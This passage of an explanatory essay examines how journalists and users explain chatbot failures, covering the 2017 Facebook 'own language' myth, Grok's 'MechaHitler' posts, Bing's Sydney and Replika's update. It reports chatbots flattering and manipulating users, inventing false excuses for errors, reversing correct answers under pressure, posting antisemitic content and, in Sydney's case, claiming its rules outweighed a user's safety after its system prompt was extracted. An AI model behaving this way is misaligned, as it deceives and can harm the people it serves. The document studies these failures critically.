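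The researchers then improved the bot by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Two copies negotiated with each other, and the reward depended on the deal. When the researchers updated both copies, the bots' English drifted. Neither bot gained anything by writing as people do, and if one began to use a word strangely, the other could adapt. One bot wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" many more times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

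To solve the problem, the researchers kept one copy fixed so it continued to respond like the people it had imitated, and they trained the other on human dialogues again after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. When they tested the finished bots on people, few seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story changed:

- On 14 June, Facebook published a post about the research. It mentioned in passing that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating" and that the researchers had prevented this. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) still described the researchers' response as a "tweak".
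- On 14 July, the design site Co.Design asked in a headline whether we should stop AI from inventing languages. According to Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, the article put Facebook's reaction as "Then they stopped it." It also explained that Facebook had wanted bots that could talk to people.
- The next day, Elon Musk called AI a threat to human civilisation, and later in July he quarrelled publicly with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg about it.
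- From 29 July, one site after another reported a shutdown. Inquisitr's story led to one in Tech Times, which the Indian news agency IANS cited, and most of the Indian outlets then took theirs from IANS. IANS placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

The last detail cannot be right, because Facebook had already described the drift and the remedy in June. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported with some contempt that, by 1 August, The Sun was asking whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

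The false story was partly true. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes fact-checkers that the researchers "stopped those experiments" in which the bots misused English, but that there was no panic and the project continued. He said that by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down an AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that Facebook had probably shut the system down for a moment to reprogram it. The later stories mostly got the motive wrong. They left out the researchers' dull reason for stopping, so readers had to supply one, and Musk had just given them a frightening one. Every retelling kept Facebook's own phrase, "developed their own language", but omitted why the bots' language had drifted.

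Despite corrections, the story was circulating on social media again in July 2021, often with pictures of sinister robots, according to Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021). A similar story appeared in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a discussion site where only bots may post, seemed to be asking for private channels where people couldn't read their messages. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that someone checked the three most popular screenshots and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI and the third showed a post that did not exist. Batra told Kahn that the bots' training data probably included coverage of the 2017 experiment, so some of them may have been imitating the false story.

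Batra also thinks these episodes reveal more about people than about bots, because "we want to see another being". That may be true, but the headlines are weak evidence for it, since they mainly show what editors expected people to click on.

### Why Grok praised Hitler

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that his company xAI had "significantly" improved its chatbot, Grok. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were repeatedly found among left-wing extremists. xAI deleted many of the posts and stopped Grok's text replies that day. Within a week, people had offered at least four explanations.

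Journalists first looked at Grok's system prompt, which xAI published. Over the holiday weekend, the company had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and it removed the instruction on 8 July. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treated the instruction as the apparent cause, and also quoted Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, on the toxic material that language models learn from.

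Musk's explanation on 9 July came closer to blaming trolls. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Users did goad it, and NPR found neo-Nazi accounts getting it to recommend a second Holocaust. But the historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok's most widely shared antisemitic post was unprovoked, according to The Truth International.

xAI gave a fuller account on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software that prepares Grok's instructions, "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, the company said, this update had added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI identified as the culprits. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third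 to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. As a result, xAI explained, Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and amplified any hate speech already in the thread.

This account has an advantage over the others because xAI says its engineers tested it with "ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad behaviour went away. It also makes some sense of Johnston's objection, since a bot that copies the tone of a thread could post something antisemitic without being asked. However, outsiders could not repeat the tests on the system as it was on 8 July. Maginative also reported that, on the day of the statement, Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant a more general difficulty, but he was blaming the part of the system that xAI had just cleared.

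The rival explanation was that Grok behaved as its owner, Elon Musk, intended. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn, who said that every model is aligned to some set of ideals. xAI had also repeatedly attributed politically convenient behaviour to somebody's mistake, which invites suspicion. Czopek lists earlier incidents. In February 2025, Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok's answers about baseball and taxes mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification".

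Nothing in this evidence shows that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. There is much better support for a weaker version of the owner-intent explanation, because somebody at the company wrote the instruction about offending people, even if its return was an accident, and Musk had openly asked for a bot of that kind. This version is compatible with xAI's account of the fault. There is also some support for the missing-filter explanation. According to a post on 8 July, xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", so any earlier checks were evidently not good enough to do this.

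### The chatbot as a witness

xAI published its apology from the @grok account, which also posts the model's automatic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* made clear in its headline that people had written it. The radio station site KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) attributed the same apology to the bot.

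That confusion did little harm, because xAI really had apologised. A worse case came at the turn of the year, after Grok produced sexualised images of children. Several outlets reported that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology and that xAI had not commented. Within 24 hours Grok had also produced a post telling critics to deal with it, according to *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) named Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC among the outlets that had treated the apology as real.

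A chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence. The model writes what suits the request, so a person who asks for remorse will usually get it. It also has no access to the company's code changes or decisions unless someone puts them into its prompt or it finds them online. On the evening of 8 July, Grok called its posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI later said the fault lay in the instructions, not the model. When users asked Grok in May why it had questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, it cited "an unauthorized change to my programming", as The Week's *What Elon Musk's Grok AI controversy reveals about chatbots* reported. xAI had already used nearly the same words about the South Africa posts, so Grok could have been repeating the company's explanation rather than independently confirming it.

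Techdirt says that no language model ever "admits" to anything. This is right about apologies, but a model's output can still be a useful clue because it can repeat instructions from the prompt. Users discovered the February instruction about Musk and Trump by asking Grok to show its reasoning, and an xAI engineer then confirmed that the instruction was real. Reporters could rely on the engineer's confirmation, but they would not have had it without Grok's output.

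Journalists quote chatbots partly because the companies won't talk to them. The technology writer Casey Newton told User Mag that he had some sympathy for reporters whose only response was a reply from Grok. But User Mag argued that these quotes help the company by making it look as if somebody has taken responsibility. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* also accused journalists of letting xAI avoid responsibility.

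Companies often stay silent after AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. Editors began tagging official responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and operated the system, which made it clear whom to ask. The percentage is only a rough guide to chatbot failures, because the database depends on what people submit and also covers car crashes and deepfakes. It also does not show whom the news blamed.

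### Human terms in AI news, and their effect on readers

Headlines about apologetic chatbots are extreme cases. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) labelled a more ordinary sample of 49 articles about AI, published by BBC News, The New York Times and The Register in May and June 2023. It found anthropomorphic language in 88% of the articles, but a single sentence was enough for an article to count, and three-quarters of the 756 claims in the articles contained no anthropomorphic language.

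Most of the human terms in news articles were ambiguous, such as "the model learnt", which specialists use as a technical term. Explicit claims, for example that a model "understands" or "knows" something, made up 7.3% of all claims in the articles and 2.9% in abstracts of scientific papers on language technology. Journalists used human terms in about as many of their claims as the scientists did, but they chose explicit ones more often.

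Counts of anthropomorphism in news coverage depend on the method. *When Algorithms 'Think'*, a student thesis on 8,062 news articles, compared two automatic methods for detecting anthropomorphism and found that they picked up different aspects of it.

Neither study tested readers, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did, with 815 American participants in the final analysis. Most read articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version written in human terms, which included the statement that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read about "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants judged several scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked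 the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including all three about responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on how much responsibility readers gave to the user and to the AI. Articles could change readers' views, since a separate group who read about the dangers of AI became more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

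This is fairly good evidence that a few human verbs in a neutral article don't immediately change whom people blame. It is weaker evidence about the coverage of Tay or Grok. Hou and colleagues deliberately used explanatory articles with no particular stance, and they tested people after one sitting. They did not show people a story in which a chatbot apologises or is corrupted by trolls, and such stories change the facts readers have as well as the verbs.

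## How users explain chatbot errors in interviews and chat logs

Most chatbot failures never reach the news. A chatbot invents a reference, flatters someone who wanted criticism or forgets an instruction, and only the user sees it. Researchers have interviewed users and read their conversations to learn how they explain these failures. Users suspect the company, the model or themselves. Trolls and bad influences, which featured heavily in the arguments about Tay, rarely come up, probably because nobody else takes part in the conversation.

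### Eleven manipulative replies

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Each person saw eleven short conversations based on real incidents, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. In one conversation, the user has stopped taking their medication and feels they are on a spiritual path. In the manipulative reply, the chatbot says it is "so proud" of them, while in the neutral one it warns of the risk and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. In another, the user asks which colour of light will help them sleep, and the manipulative reply includes a list of lamps to buy.

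The participants did not know that the researchers had written one reply in each pair to be manipulative, but the interviewers asked them whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Of the 34 participants, 31 said the list of lamps did, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, which others took for ordinary politeness. People would probably notice less without an interviewer's question or a second reply to compare. One participant found the praise for stopping medication "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after seeing the neutral reply.

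### Who meant it, and who was to blame

Participants who noticed something wrong explained it in different ways. Some thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others said it was only predicting text, or that its training had biased it. Some accepted that a chatbot has no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. Many suspected that the company's interests were responsible, and one said that everyone expects advertising to be "part of the business model".

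The researchers argue that these explanations affected whom people blamed. Participants who thought the behaviour was designed deliberately usually blamed the company. In the fake counsellor case, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. Participants who thought the fault came from the way the model works tended to blame the model. When a chatbot supplied academic references that did not exist, 13 people blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In the flattery case, six people blamed the user for falling for it, and one participant complained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

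The link between explanation and blame is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did not count how many people held each explanation, or check whether those who attributed an intention to the chatbot were the ones who blamed it. The scenarios also differed in ways other than how people explained them. A fake licence looks like somebody's decision, while a false reference looks like a mistake, so participants may just have been judging each case on its own details. The interviewers also named the model as a possible culprit, which made it an easier answer to give.

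Seeing an intention in the chatbot doesn't settle who is responsible. One participant described the chatbot as "echoing your view so you stay engaged", and the company presumably benefits when users stay engaged. But the company may not have planned the flattery, which can result from training a model on people's ratings, because people often rate agreeable replies highly. Someone who wrongly suspects a plot can therefore still be right that the company's training caused the behaviour.

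A much larger survey also found that few people blame users. YouGov asked over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) blamed the company using the chatbot, while 26% blamed its developer and 3% blamed the customers. The interviews don't show how people divided blame between companies and developers, because the researchers treated the two as one group.

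### When there really is a hidden agenda

Researchers usually can't check whether a user who senses an agenda in a chatbot is right. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) avoided this problem by creating the agenda themselves. They had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot with goals and conversational strategies that the participants did not know about. Sometimes Day kept asking about a person's feelings, which made it seem more intentional and left some people feeling pushed. At other times it said it was bored and changed the subject. People thought it was deliberately taking over, and one participant said it had "a mind of its own."

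In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants felt more in control once they knew, while others were disenchanted to see how Day was controlled.

The people who felt steered were right, but it was the researchers who intended to steer them, and the bot's "mind" was partly a set of instructions. This makes it more reasonable than it may sound for users to suspect, without proof, that a chatbot's owner intended its behavior. But everyone in the study talked to a bot that was set up to steer them, so we can't use it to estimate how often people feel steered when no one intends it.

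### Where users think answers come from

How people explain a false statement depends on where they think the chatbot got it. Li and colleagues found in focus groups that folk theories of chatbots mainly concern where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect from it. They conclude that these theories shape people's strategies for using chatbots.

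People's most common theory about where a chatbot's answers come from may be wrong. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a poll that asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Forty-five percent of respondents thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it was following a script. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it was guessing which words should come next. Lin also notes that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one.

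Users who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database are likely to blame a false answer on a bad entry, and may ask the chatbot where it found the information. They would have more reason to check the answer elsewhere if they thought the chatbot predicted words, because there may be no entry to find. The database belief is less wrong now that many chatbots search the web, but a model still writes the answer and can misreport the search results.

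In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, participants' strategies for dealing with chatbot manipulation depended on what they thought caused it. People who expected the chatbot to follow orders planned to tell it that they weren't buying anything, or to ask for facts without flattery. Others would check its answers against another source. Those who thought the behaviour was built in saw little point in any of this. "The only thing I can do is not use it," one said about a politically slanted answer.

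### Correcting, testing and scolding ChatGPT

Chat logs show what people do when a chatbot makes a mistake, rather than what they say they would do. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. Users got free, anonymous access in return for letting the collectors keep the logs.

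Erdal kept only conversations in English that had at least six messages, contained no computer code and were mostly free of toxic language. This left 97,729. He then searched them for users' words such as "wrong" and "actually", and for repeated apologies from ChatGPT. He found 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several messages, and analysed six of them in detail. He describes four ways in which users held the chatbot to account:

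| What the user does | Example from the logs |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the chatbot | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" |
| Asks for something the user already knows | Requesting a passage that the user has already looked up on a website |
| Suggests a reason for the error and asks the chatbot to confirm it | "did you hallucinate?" |
| Complains | "wrong again. I have to find it myself." |

Users sometimes tell a chatbot it is wrong without giving it any information to correct the error. One user quoted a few lines of a hymn, and ChatGPT named the wrong hymn. The user replied only "thats not the right song". After two more wrong guesses, the user typed the correct title in capital letters, and ChatGPT answered that the user was mistaken.

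Asking for a known passage works as a test of ChatGPT. One user asked where ancient Greek texts mention laurels for Olympic athletes, and ChatGPT quoted a passage that was not on the page it linked to. When the user asked for the full text of that section, ChatGPT produced a longer version of the same false quotation, and the user left without comment. Testing ChatGPT was also one of the main things 24 middle-school students did with it in focus groups held by Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues.

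The first and third examples in the table come from the same conversation. A user asked ChatGPT to describe the asteroid Perdix, and it gave the asteroid's number as 11195. The user suggested 8758, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The user then asked why it had said 11195 and whether this was a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement by a chatbot. ChatGPT denied this and blamed "an error in the information provided".

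The user politely insisted, "i think you may have hallucinated". ChatGPT replied that it couldn't hallucinate because it had no sensations. When the user pointed out that AI hallucination is well known, ChatGPT acknowledged that the word can be a metaphor for false output, but still called its own false output an error rather than a hallucination. The user asked where it had found the incorrect information, and ChatGPT answered that there was no specific source and that it had possibly "conflated two separate pieces of information". The user then gave up on getting an explanation and asked for an overview of "Perdix (8758)", this time with the right number.

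The user seems to have held two theories at once. The user knew that chatbots are prone to "hallucination", which is a technical explanation, but still asked where ChatGPT had found the number, as if it looked up facts, and asked it to confirm that it had hallucinated, as if it could examine its own mistakes.

### Why the chatbot's reason is usually invented

Asking people why they made a mistake can be useful because they may remember what they were thinking. When the user asked about the asteroid's number, ChatGPT had the text of the conversation, including its wrong answer, but no record of why it gave that answer. Like Grok when a user asked it to apologise, it wrote what suited the request, in this case an apology and a reason. Erdal calls this "performative accountability".

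The invented reason can include events that never happened. Another user asked ChatGPT for a link to a laptop's support page and got three broken links in a row. When the user complained, ChatGPT replied that the link "may have changed since I last checked". It had never checked, and had only written something that looked like a web address. The excuse is harmful because it makes a made-up link look like an outdated one, so a user who believes it has no reason to distrust the next link.

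Pressure from the user can change a chatbot's answer as well as the reason it gives. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito, who asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. The chatbot said no, although it is. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised, claimed to have misspoken and gave the right answer. They then asked whether it was sure now, and it went back to the wrong answer.

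Erdal considers such explanations essentially meaningless, which is a little too strong. ChatGPT was right that the asteroid's number had no specific source, since the model wrote it from patterns in its training. But it could have said this about almost any error, so the explanation is general knowledge about language models and not evidence about this mistake. A current chatbot that has just searched the web is better able to explain an error, because the pages it opened may be part of the conversation. Users can then reasonably ask which page a claim came from and check the answer.

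### Forgetting and refusing

One user in the logs almost never asked ChatGPT for explanations. This person wanted a paragraph about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian court case in which a patient won the right to have her respirator disconnected. ChatGPT wrote about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got the same story and opened a new conversation. There, ChatGPT described Nancy B. as a 17-year-old whose parents had refused blood transfusions.

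The user made two short corrections. ChatGPT replied "You are correct" both times, but described Nancy B. as being in a vegetative state in the first reply and in a coma in the second, even though the user had just said that she made the decision herself. The user then pasted 175 words about the case, and ChatGPT paraphrased them. In its next reply, it claimed that her parents had disagreed with her, which the pasted text contradicted. The user only told it to leave out the family.

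Eleven hours later, the user returned to the same conversation to ask for more. Erdal takes this as a sign that the user understood how ChatGPT's replies depend on earlier messages. On this reading, the user abandoned a conversation when its contents seemed to be causing errors, and returned to one that contained the corrections. But the user may just have left the page open.

Either way, the user in the Nancy B. case behaved sensibly. Lin describes two opposite misconceptions about a chatbot's memory, that it remembers everything about its user and that it remembers nothing, and this user avoided both, at least in practice. Someone who holds the first may think a chatbot has permanently learned from a correction, and will then be puzzled or annoyed when the error returns in a new chat. Someone who holds the second has no reason to go back to an old conversation.

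Before asking for the link, the person with the laptop had asked ChatGPT to read its manual. ChatGPT said it couldn't access the manual, and the user replied "Got it" and moved on. But the same user complained bitterly about the broken links, which ChatGPT had offered with "Yes, of course!" Although this is only one conversation, it suggests that users can accept a limitation if the chatbot states it plainly but resent a promise it doesn't keep.

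### Calling it a tool and treating it as a person

The complaint about the links ended, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The user calls ChatGPT a robot they have, then addresses it as a man who owes them an answer. Erdal proposes the word "socioinstrument" for a tool that people regard as faulty but still expect to answer for its faults. The user in the Nancy B. case did something similar over a longer period, first restarting ChatGPT as if it were a frozen program and later thanking it.

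*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* offers a reason for this kind of switching. In 2025, the researchers interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used chatbots. Many kept using chatbots even though they thought the tools harmed their writing or skills. The researchers describe a cycle in which a failure alerts the student to a risk, the student takes precautions, such as checking the output, and then finds a justification for continuing, such as saving time. The next failure starts the cycle again.

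The researchers count switching between "tool" and "person" among these precautions. They draw on earlier research that found people forgive a machine's errors more easily if they see it as a social being that can make mistakes. A student who sees a false reference as a simple mistake can forgive the chatbot without asking whether it is reliable. Thinking of it as a tool presumably helps in other situations, such as when a student wants to feel that the work is still their own.

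One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* saw flattery as the chatbot's way of "keeping the conversation pleasant", and welcomed an unexpected personal question because they would be chatting for fun. But when the chatbot gave a slanted political answer, the same participant talked about a model that users can't change.

People may also switch between treating a chatbot as a person and as a program without any purpose. Calling the chatbot "Mister" didn't help the laptop's owner get a working link, and was probably sarcasm. Chatbots call themselves "I" and apologise, so it is natural to answer them as if they were people, and CNTI's interviewees used human words partly because they had no others. Convenience explains some of the switching, but a person who says "it lied to me" and "it's just a program" in the same hour isn't necessarily managing a risk.

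### Private chats and public posts

Interviews can reveal failures that users never post about because they haven't noticed them. Half of the participants who saw the flattering reply noticed nothing wrong with it. Logs also preserve routine moments that screenshots leave out, such as a correction that worked or a user leaving without comment. Lee Luda's fans chose which parts of their chats to show and sometimes mocked a bot they had been kind to in private. WildChat's users knew that someone was collecting their conversations, but they weren't choosing excerpts for an audience.

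However, a chat log doesn't show what the user believed. Erdal could not ask the user who wrote "did you hallucinate?" whether it was a sincere question, a test or a joke. He also looked for people who kept complaining, which leaves out anyone who gave up after the first error, so his 24 conversations can't show how common any of the four responses is. The models in the logs are old, and invented links are probably rarer now that chatbots can search the web.

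In interviews, researchers could ask people what they meant, but the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* were judging someone else's conversation, so their own health and money were not at stake. They were also young, and many were studying computing or related subjects. Older people who rarely use chatbots might blame the company less, or themselves more.

Neither method helps much when a user suspects that the chatbot has changed for everyone. A user can't tell from one conversation whether a bad reply is a one-off mistake or the result of a new policy, and has to ask whether other users have seen the same thing.

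## Why users call a restricted chatbot lobotomised

In February 2023, users accused Microsoft and Luka of lobotomising their chatbots. Microsoft had limited conversations with Bing Chat, and Luka had stopped its companion app, Replika, from taking part in erotic role play.

A lobotomy is a now-abandoned operation in which surgeons cut connections in the front of the brain. It made some patients calmer but left many dull and passive. People who call a chatbot lobotomised mean that an update made it worse, but they also imply that it had a personality, that the company removed this to make the chatbot easier to manage, and that it is no longer the same chatbot despite keeping its name.

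Users who talk this way disagree about what happened to the personality. Some think it is still there behind the restrictions, so they look for a prompt that will let it out. Others think the company has destroyed it, so they grieve or demand the old version back. Adding a filter or shortening conversations leaves the model's weights unchanged, so "silenced" is closer to the truth than "damaged" in those cases. Retraining does change the weights, and it can make a model duller. But even an untouched model can play many characters, none of them its one true personality, and the prompt strongly influences which one the user meets.

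### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to its first testers on 7 February 2023. It used a model from OpenAI and could search the web. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its system prompt, which included its internal name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name.

Some of its messages were hostile. When a user asked about showings of the new *Avatar* film, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user off for arguing. It told Marvin von Hagen, who had also published its rules, that those rules mattered more than not harming him. Other messages were affectionate. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

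Earlier in that conversation, Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person hides. The chatbot answered that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. The idea of a captive Sydney therefore came partly from the chatbot's own messages. Those messages are poor evidence that Sydney was captive, because the chatbot wrote them in response to a question about a hidden self.

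On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Bing Chat also began to end conversations when people asked about its feelings. Ars Technica collected protests from Reddit and reported that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the bot. One user called Sydney a shell of its former self and compared the limits to cutting off the legs of a toddler learning to walk. Another planned to uninstall Microsoft's browser and go back to ChatGPT. Some people adopted the slogan "Free Sydney".

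People disagreed about what caused the strange messages. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed out a model without the training on human ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. If he was right, Sydney was an unfinished product, not a suppressed personality.

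Microsoft's explanation accounts for Roose's conversation and the limits, but not for the hostile replies that came early in a chat. Gwern's could account for both kinds of behaviour, but outsiders couldn't check it. Both explanations could be true, since a poorly trained model may drift further in a long conversation. Fans of Sydney could point to one real secret, the name in the system prompt, but a code name isn't evidence of a hidden self. Their theory was also hard to refute, because they could attribute strange replies to the real Sydney and bland ones to the lobotomy.

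### Replika removes erotic role play

Bing's testers had known Sydney for less than two weeks, while some Replika users had spent years with their companions. Users choose a companion's name and appearance, and subscribers can make it a friend, sibling, partner or spouse. Paying users could also use it for erotic role play.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play in every country. Companions that had previously taken part now answered, "let's change the subject".

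Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, described Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had spent three years with a Replika named Lily Rose. Butterworth said that after the change she was a shell of her former self, and that she knew it. Another user, quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025), compared the experience to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy and will never be the same". Butterworth credits Lily Rose with awareness of her own decline, while the other user only makes a comparison about what happened to the person left behind.

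### The posts before and after the change

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) did the most thorough research on the Replika change, in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They collected 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, and used software to classify each post by tone and emotion. Before the change, users wrote about 93 posts a day, with roughly as many positive as negative. Afterwards they wrote about 374 a day, of which 141 were negative and 60 positive. The negative share rose from about 25% to 38%.

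The team later published a larger analysis of 54,861 posts, which also covered ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that, in this analysis, the share of negative posts for Replika rose from 13% before the change to 38% after it. The starting figure is about half that in the first version, so the size of the jump probably depends on how researchers select and classify the posts. On ChatGPT's forum, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. This smaller rise is consistent with people being less attached to a general assistant than to a companion.

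Many Replika users complained as customers. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, while posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or 0.65% of the posts after the change. The same person can make both kinds of complaint. One user was "angry, grieving" and wanted revenge, and another was disgusted that Luka had kept the payment for a year's subscription to a product that no longer existed.

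The software also classified more posts as joyful after the change, which surprised the researchers. Many of these were jokes, ironic remarks, fond memories or tips for getting round the filter. Some users ridiculed their own Replikas for behaving inconsistently.

### Whether it was still the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change. They borrow the idea from research on how people judge one another. When someone has a disease such as dementia, a change in moral character or personality is more likely than memory loss to make others feel that the person has become somebody else. This may be why "lobotomy" seemed the right word to users. A Replika could still use its owner's name and refer to earlier chats, but it no longer behaved like a partner.

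To test the idea, the researchers surveyed 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada in April and May 2023. All had noticed the change, and 88% saw their Replika as a partner. On 100-point scales, they rated their agreement with the claim that their Replika was not the same one as before, and with statements about the effects of the change.

| Statement about the effect of the change | Extra agreement for each extra point on "not the same Replika" |
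|---|---|
| I mourned the loss of my original Replika | 0.67 points |
| I asked for a refund, or thought of asking | 0.64 points |
| It negatively affected my mental health | 0.53 points |
| My earlier conversations were more valuable | 0.43 points |
| I signed a petition for the original Replika, or would sign one | 0.30 points |

If one user rated the identity statement 10 points higher than another, we would expect the first user's mourning to be almost 7 points higher. Identity discontinuity also predicted devaluation, the researchers' term for seeing the new version as worth less than the old one.

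The survey can't show that the perceived loss of identity caused the mourning. Someone who is upset may agree more strongly with every complaint. The statements also overlap, because a person who mourns an "original Replika" has already accepted that the current one is different. Participants were also remembering a loss that Luka had at least partly reversed. By the time of the survey, the company had let existing users go back to the old version, and 81% of the participants said they had done so.

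Among the free-text comments on which two raters agreed, 47% described a break in the companion's identity. Just over half of these described a completely different AI, while 36% described something more like a deviation. One participant wrote of a companion, "She has been basically lobotomized", and complained that her speech had become short and distant. Another blamed Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, and said that the company "gave the app a lobotomy".

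### How close users felt, and what they expected to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues also asked whether these users had something to mourn. They recruited 101 people from Replika forums and had them rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap. On all three measures, they rated Replika above strangers, colleagues, brands, apps and a close friend, and below only a close family member.

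For another survey, the researchers worked with Replika's chief executive to recruit 120 users from its official forum and Discord channel. Participants imagined that various things had ceased to exist. They rated their disappointment before their mourning, so that they wouldn't use the mourning questions to express disappointment. Replika scored 64 out of 100 for mourning, against 75 for a pet, 55 for a favourite game character, 54 for a favourite app and 47 for a favourite brand. The difference between Replika and the other technologies was small to moderate, at 0.32 to 0.57 standard deviations. However, participants expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of an app or a car as by the loss of their Replika.

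These users evidently expected to feel something other than ordinary disappointment. But they also gave a favourite brand nearly half the maximum score for mourning, and few people actually mourn a brand, so the comparison between scores is more informative than the 64 on its own. Both samples consist of volunteers from fan forums, which probably excludes people who tried Replika briefly and lost interest.

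### Experiments with imaginary updates

Surveys of people who experienced the Replika change couldn't isolate its effects, so the researchers ran three experiments. They recruited users of AI companions, excluding those who used only general assistants such as ChatGPT, and randomly assigned them to imagine different updates. In two of the experiments, some participants read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, but otherwise thought and acted as before.

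| Participants analysed | Imagined situation | Average mourning out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | No change, with a free subscription | 8 |
| | No change, with a lifetime subscription | 16 |
| | Companion turns cold, with a free subscription | 45 |
| | Companion turns cold, with a lifetime subscription | 59 |
| 320 | No change | 8 |
| | No change, but users can go back to the old version | 16 |
| | Companion turns cold | 51 |
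| | Companion turns cold, but users can go back | 39 |
| 302 | No change | 14 |
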